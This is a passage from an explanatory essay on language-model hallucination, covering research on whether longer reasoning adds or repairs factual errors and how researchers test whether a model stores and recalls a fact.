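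Zhang and colleagues asked the models, in separate conversations, to check the false claims in their own explanations. ChatGPT rejected 67 percent and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent. The researchers concluded that the models had made these errors to stay consistent with their first answer, not for lack of knowledge. However, all the claims were false, so a model that always answered "no" would have rejected 100 percent. The evidence is better when the model also supplied the right fact. GPT-4, for example, had claimed that Senator John P. Hale went to the University of Pennsylvania, but it correctly named Bowdoin when asked separately.

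The accuracy figures have a similar weakness. GPT-4 got only 16.6 percent of the questions right and ChatGPT 39.9 percent, but every number they were asked about was prime, so the correct answer was always "yes", and the correct answer to all the other questions was "no". A tendency to answer "yes" or "no" could therefore have changed the scores greatly.

When the prompt told the models to think step by step, they got all the senator questions right, and their error rates fell to 10 percent or less on primes and 30 percent or less on flights. Reasoning before answering evidently prevented many errors. But in about 95 percent of GPT-4's remaining errors, an early false step still led to further false claims that the model could reject when asked about them separately. Thinking by default should make committing to an answer too early less of a problem today, but a false step within the thinking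 can still lead to others.

### More false claims from o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported that both models made more false claims about people than the older o1. All three models think before answering. The test, PersonQA, asks questions about people using publicly available facts.

| PersonQA result (%) | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 | 59 | 36 |
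| Hallucination rate | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| Remainder | 37 | 8 | 16 |

OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims, both true and false, and that o4-mini was a smaller model with less knowledge. It also wrote that the cause needed more research. If the hallucination rate is a share of all questions, as the company's SimpleQA figures suggest, the remainder in the table is roughly how often each model abstained. On that reading, o3 answered 29 more questions in every hundred than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. This supports OpenAI's explanation for o3 and looks like a greater willingness to guess. More guessing can't fully explain the results for o4-mini, which got fewer questions right than o1 despite answering more.

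The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI seemed to have published no further details of PersonQA, and he doubted that the figures justified dozens of headlines.

Other researchers looked for a cause in the training. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) tested 12 models and found more hallucinations after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long examples of thinking. Mistakes in the intermediate steps were the most common source of these hallucinations. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) attributed the increase to incomplete post-training, because it appeared in models that had received only reinforcement learning or only fine-tuning on examples. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes the question as still disputed and cites studies in which reinforcement learning made models abstain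 less, which fits the PersonQA figures for o3.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied how long 14 models reasoned and told most of them to answer only if sure. On SimpleQA, longer reasoning raised the share of wrong answers by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, more than 15 for GPT-5-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95 percent of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned for less time. The two models that made fewer errors with longer reasoning did so mostly by abstaining more often.

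The thinking sometimes expressed growing confidence without evidence. When asked about an award, gpt-oss-20b first wrote "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and stated the same wrong year fairly confidently. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. They also found that, on average, the wrong answer first appeared 46 percent of the way through the thinking at low effort and 17 percent at high effort. However, the thinking was more than eight times as long at high effort, so the answer probably appeared after more tokens. The fact that the answer kept recurring is therefore stronger evidence than how early it first appeared.

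Later models show that thinking doesn't have to lead to more false claims. With web access, GPT-5 made major factual errors in far fewer responses than o3. The share of responses with a major error then rose from 7.3 percent for GPT-5 with thinking to 8.8 percent for GPT-5.1, before falling to 5.8 percent for GPT-5.2, according to the website Aigazine's summary of a later OpenAI system card. Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, measured at high effort, shows that a model can think at length and still abstain.

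### When thinking repairs an error and when it adds one

Thinking is most likely to repair an error when the model has stored the fact but fails to recall it from the question. That is why thinking recovered far more stored facts than missing ones on WikiProfile. It can also help a model apply what it knows, as it did for Claude and DeepSeek on the questions about scientists. More thinking can't supply a missing fact that the model can't infer from anything else.

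Whether thinking adds an error in that case depends partly on what the model would have done without it. A model that would have abstained may now guess, as gpt-oss-20b did in Zhao and colleagues' tests. A model that already guesses has fewer abstentions to lose. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested the larger gpt-oss-120b on about 125,000 questions in Arabic:

| Thinking effort | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Thinking tokens per right answer |
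|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.9 | 80.8 | 1.3 | 456 |
| Medium | 21.6 | 75.9 | 2.5 | 1,716 |
| High | 23.8 | 73.6 | 2.6 | 6,296 |

Here, more thinking reduced the number of wrong answers, but token use rose rapidly. The model spent most of the extra tokens on facts it did not have, and usually still got them wrong. The high-effort scores are probably too favourable because they leave out many responses in which the model ran out of space before finishing.

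How often thinking models hallucinate may depend more on how they were trained than on how long they think. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about things that don't exist, found that thinking models hallucinated more than other models. But letting them think longer did not raise the rate, and gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort.

Thinking can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes this in Qwen3 models, which answered some trivia questions correctly without thinking and incorrectly with it. The paper suggests that when a model is uncertain of a fact, longer thinking may lead it to confuse similar names or build on unsupported associations.

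The same trade-off appears when a model doesn't need to recall any facts. In the artificial worlds of *HalluWorld*, thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7 to 1.7 percent on questions about what it could observe directly, but raised it from 20.1 to 25.2 percent on questions about the results of actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect that careful rereading helps with direct observations, while predicting what happens next gives a model more chances to make up a plausible intermediate step and continue from it.

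## What it takes to say that a model knows a fact

Calderon and colleagues report that GPT-5 has stored 95 percent of the facts in WikiProfile but can recall only 62 percent of them without thinking. Someone could reasonably call either number the share of these facts that GPT-5 knows. In much of the dispute over whether errors come from missing knowledge or failed recall, the two sides accept the same measurements but disagree about which test a model has to pass to count as knowing a fact.

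### Five tests of one fact

Different tests of whether a model knows a fact can give very different results. Suppose an invented bridge, the Ostrey bridge, opened in 1887. A model gives 1887 a probability of 0.40 when asked for the year, and 0.30 when the question is reworded. When asked, in either of two wordings, which bridge in the county opened in 1887, it names the Ostrey bridge with a probability of 0.05. When given the first half of a local history page, it continues with 1887 with a probability of 0.90. A probe on its hidden states scores 1887 above four wrong years. Each test except the probe uses eight samples per prompt.

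| Test | Chance of passing | Does the model know the year? | Label for the wrong answer 1889 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one answer to the direct question is right | 98% | Yes | Not retrieved |
| More than half the answers to the direct question are right | 17% | Probably not | Missing |
| More than half are right for every wording and direction | Almost 0% | No | Missing |
| More than half the completions of the page are right | 99.5% | Yes | Not retrieved |
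| The probe ranks 1887 first | Passes | Yes | Not retrieved |

The same probabilities are compatible with three different labels. A researcher would write "missing" in the second and third rows only if they ran no other test. Calderon and colleagues combine the third and fourth, so they would call this a recall failure. Someone who subtracts a point for each wrong answer would call it a guess, because under that rule the model should have abstained.

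Whether a model counts as knowing a fact can also depend on the sampling settings. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of passing the second test from 17 percent to about 63 percent, even though the model's weights stay the same.

### Passing by luck

Now suppose a second model has never seen the year but has read enough about Victorian bridges to narrow it down to ten equally plausible ones. If there are m equally plausible answers and a researcher draws k samples, the chance of at least one hit is:

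1 − (1 − 1/m)^k

| Equally plausible answers | At least one right in 8 | At least one right in 100 | More than half of 8 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, as in a yes-or-no question | 99.6% | Almost 100% | 36% |
| 10, as with the bridge | 57% | 99.997% | 0.04% |
| 365, as with a birthday | 2.2% | 24% | Almost 0% |

With ten plausible years, one right answer in 100 is therefore no evidence that the model has stored anything. The majority test rules out nearly all such lucky guesses, except on yes-or-no questions, but it also rules out the first model, even though that model favours the right year.

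In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues allowed up to 100 tries per question, which gave models more chances to guess right by luck. They reduced this problem in one of their two datasets by choosing four kinds of question with a large range of possible answers. Yang and colleagues sorted training questions by how often a model got them right and set aside those with one or two right answers in 128 tries, because they couldn't distinguish these from noise.

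Researchers can also subtract the expected luck from an average. *CLADE* (2026) asked a small Qwen model to choose which of five diseases a drug treats, for drugs whose Wikipedia articles don't name the disease. The model chose correctly 25.1 percent of the time, where chance is 20 percent. The correction is:

Share known = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.251 − 0.200) / (1 − 0.200) = 6.4%

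The same formula works for repeated sampling. If a model gave at least one right answer in eight tries on 70 percent of questions like the one about the bridge, the share known would be (0.70 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about 30 percent. The formula doesn't show which facts the model knows, and it assumes that the model either knows a fact or guesses evenly among all the options.

### Right for the wrong reason

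A model can also be consistently right about a fact it hasn't stored. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of a model that says Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden. It may have stored her birthplace, or it may only associate Swedish-sounding names with Sweden. They examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, a set that other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. They judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on shortcuts such as associating a name with a country, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised.

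Researchers asked models about invented people to collect clear cases of shortcuts. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the question. GPT-2 XL gave confident answers about 1,868 invented facts, none of which it could have stored. Agreement across wordings is therefore weak evidence that a model has stored a fact. A model can guess that someone with a Swedish name is from Sweden, but the reverse question is harder to answer by shortcut because many names fit the country.

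Philosophers have long argued about true beliefs that people reach by luck. In a well-known example, a man sees a dog in a field, mistakes it for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but he can't see it. His belief is true and he has a reason for it, but most philosophers would say he doesn't know it.

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) restated five philosophical definitions of knowledge as conditions a language model must meet, and asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, what they thought of each.

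| Definition of knowledge | What a model would need | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Crispin Sartwell) | High confidence in the fact and everything that follows from it, with no contradictions | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | High confidence, and a sound explanation or a source in the training text | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
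| A basic state that can't be analysed further (Timothy Williamson) | The fact's presence in some store of knowledge | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| True belief from intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski) | An answer produced by a process that aims only at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that leads to correct predictions (J. L. Austin) | Mostly correct answers on relevant related facts | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

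The computer scientists' percentages come from only about 38 people. The survey also left out the requirement that true beliefs be coherent, so the philosophers may have rejected a weaker definition than Sartwell's. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 54 percent of the philosophers said no and 11 percent said yes. The computer scientists were almost evenly split: 31 percent said no and 34 percent said yes.

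Fierro and colleagues then used the definitions to test whether a small Llama 3 model knew that platypuses are mammals. Its answers were that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. The model did not know the fact by the first definition, because these answers contradict each other. It did know the fact by the second, because it could explain step by step why platypuses are mammals, and by the last, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always a good prediction.

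The first definition seems too strict. Many people would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, and few of us would conclude that they don't know what a platypus is. The definitions based on justification and virtue handle luck better, since both exclude right answers reached by guessing. But they require evidence about how the model produced its answer, which none of the five bridge tests fully provides. Even the local history page only shows that the model can produce the year when prompted with that text.

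*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) draws on a proposal that a model has a belief only if it meets conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A probe that ranks 1887 first doesn't establish use, because it shows that the hidden states contain useful information about the year but not that the model uses this information when it answers. *The Polite Liar* avoids the question of belief and argues that, because people treat a model's statements as claims to knowledge, what matters is whether the model had grounds for them. A model that says a package will arrive on Tuesday without seeing any tracking data has no grounds for saying so, even if the package arrives on Tuesday.

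### Partial and unstable knowledge

Some facts are neither clearly known nor clearly unknown to a model. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) compares how well models produce a fact with how well they check one. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right final score half the time. It accepted the right score 80 percent of the time when someone proposed it, and rejected a wrong one 88 percent of the time. If two people disagreed about a score and one of them was right, a model checking both claims at these rates would accept only the right one 70 percent of the time and only the wrong one 2.4 percent of the time.

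The gap between how well GPT-5.4 checks scores and how well it produces them could mean that it has stored many scores it can't retrieve, or that it has stored only partial information about them. Checking a score takes less information than producing it. For example, a model that had stored only which team won could reject some wrong scores without having stored the right one.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) grades partial recall separately. Its questions concern obscure facts with several verified answers. A response is complete if it gives them all, partial if it gives only some, and failed if it gives none or includes a wrong one. These grades identify incomplete answers, but they don't describe the first bridge model, whose answer is complete on some tries and wrong on others.

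Another approach treats belief as a matter of degree and measures it as a probability, but that probability depends on the prompt. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant evidence lowered models' confidence and accuracy, although it should not change a rational degree of belief. In the bridge example, 0.40 describes the model's response to one question, and 0.90 describes its response to one page. Reporting both numbers is more informative than assigning the fact to a third category.

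### What remains in dispute

Even if everyone adopted the same criterion, other disagreements would remain, such as whether models also store most facts that are more obscure than those in WikiProfile. *CLADE* found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had 3.7 times higher odds of knowing which disease a drug treats if the drug's Wikipedia article named the disease. Naming only the broader family of diseases made no difference. Facts stated in Wikipedia probably also appear more often elsewhere, so Wikipedia itself may not be the cause.

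Davidson and colleagues tested Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 models on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. On the facts with the least coverage, the models could neither produce the answer nor check it. With more coverage they could check it, and with still more they could do both, though they never fully reached this last stage on lottery numbers from any year. This suggests that strong models lack many obscure facts, although the researchers did not test whether the models could complete an original page.

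Researchers could settle whether models get obscure facts wrong mainly because of failed recall or missing knowledge. They would take an open model with published training text, find facts that appear in that text once, ten times and a hundred times, and test whether the model can complete the passages containing them. If it completes nearly all of them, recall is the main problem for obscure facts too, but if completion falls steeply as facts get rarer, the main problem is missing knowledge. Calderon and colleagues built their benchmark with an automated process that others could apply to new text, and they estimate that testing a leading model costs about $500. For closed models, the larger obstacle is that outsiders can't check what they were trained on.

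It is also unclear whether thinking helps models recall stored answers or infer them. Calderon and colleagues think the answers were stored, because the facts they tested take only one step and thinking helped much more with facts the model had encoded. They concede that inference could also explain some of this difference, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. Davidson and colleagues found that more thinking did not meaningfully improve accuracy on prices, scores and lottery numbers. Such numbers are hard or impossible to infer, so this result gives some support to the view that thinking helps through inference. However, the models may not have stored the numbers they got wrong.

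Improvement after reinforcement learning is similarly hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues trained models only on questions they had never answered correctly in 128 tries, which produced about 83 percent of the gain from training on all the questions. The models gradually answered more of these training questions correctly, which the researchers attribute to facts that were stored but suppressed. But rewarding a lucky guess also teaches the model the answer, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had stored the fact before training.

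Arbitrary facts could show whether a model stored an answer or inferred it. If thinking lets a model produce random values that it saw in training, but not similar values that researchers withheld, it must have stored the ones it saw. The training text for *Hubble* (2025), a set of models for studying memorisation, includes biographies of fictional people that would suit this test. Its developers chose each birthplace to fit the person's nationality but generated the ID number at random. A model might therefore infer the birthplace, but it could produce the ID number only from memory.

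### Planting facts in the training text

Training a model on invented facts is the cleanest test because researchers control every sentence that mentions those facts. In a 2023 experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

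When each person had one biography, the models learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with more than 99 percent accuracy. But they correctly answered only 9.7 percent of the questions about the other half. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, they got 96.6 percent right.

Probes of the model's hidden states showed why. When the model had trained on only one biography of each person, a probe could almost never identify the employer early in the text, but it succeeded nearly every time just before the employer's name. The model had linked the employer to the preceding details, such as the birth date and university, rather than to the person's name, so it could not retrieve the employer from a question that gave only the name. After training on five varied biographies of each person, the probe could read nearly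 all six facts from the hidden states soon after the person's name.

By the completion test, the model trained on single biographies had stored these facts, so its errors were recall failures. No setting for the later fine-tuning fixed them, even in a larger model that had read each biography 1,350 times, so later training cannot always repair a recall failure. Varying the text during pretraining did fix them, as did including questions about some of the people in that text. A lack of varied wording may also be why rare facts are hard to recall. However, giving only some people varied biographies also improved answers about the people who had just one. *Facts in Stats* (2025) similarly reports that models could answer questions only about facts they had seen in several sentence patterns.

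Invented facts can also show how much the wording of the question changes the result. Wang and colleagues, who taught a version of DeepSeek-R1 random digits for invented names, also asked it about names it had never seen, as a control. Applying the correction for guessing to their error rates gives these shares of facts known:

| Facts taught | Direct question (%) | Paraphrased question (%) | Question with the relation reworded (%) | Names never taught (%) |
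|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96 | 83 | 78 | 1 |
| 2,048 | 94 | 78 | 74 | 0 |
| 8,192 | 63 | 37 | 30 | 0 |
| 28,672 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The control is close to zero, as it should be. After the same training on 8,192 facts, the model knew 63 percent of them by one standard and 30 percent by another. The averages can't show whether the model had stored some digits exactly and lost the rest, or had narrowed many digits down to a few candidates.

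Davidson and colleagues followed 150 invented facts through the training of eight open models. The models learned to check a fact before they could produce it, and when training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce it before the ability to check it. When the researchers then replaced the answers in the training sentences, the models produced the new answers but accepted both old and new as correct. They would count as knowing two incompatible facts under a test based on checking, but as knowing neither under Sartwell's requirement of coherence.

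These experiments are simpler than ordinary training. Davidson and colleagues and Wang and colleagues added facts to already trained models, using short sentences that stated each fact outright. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, tried to get closer to real conditions by using web-like documents about fictional events, paired with questions that separate learning a fact from memorising the text. They report that realistic fictional documents are difficult to create.
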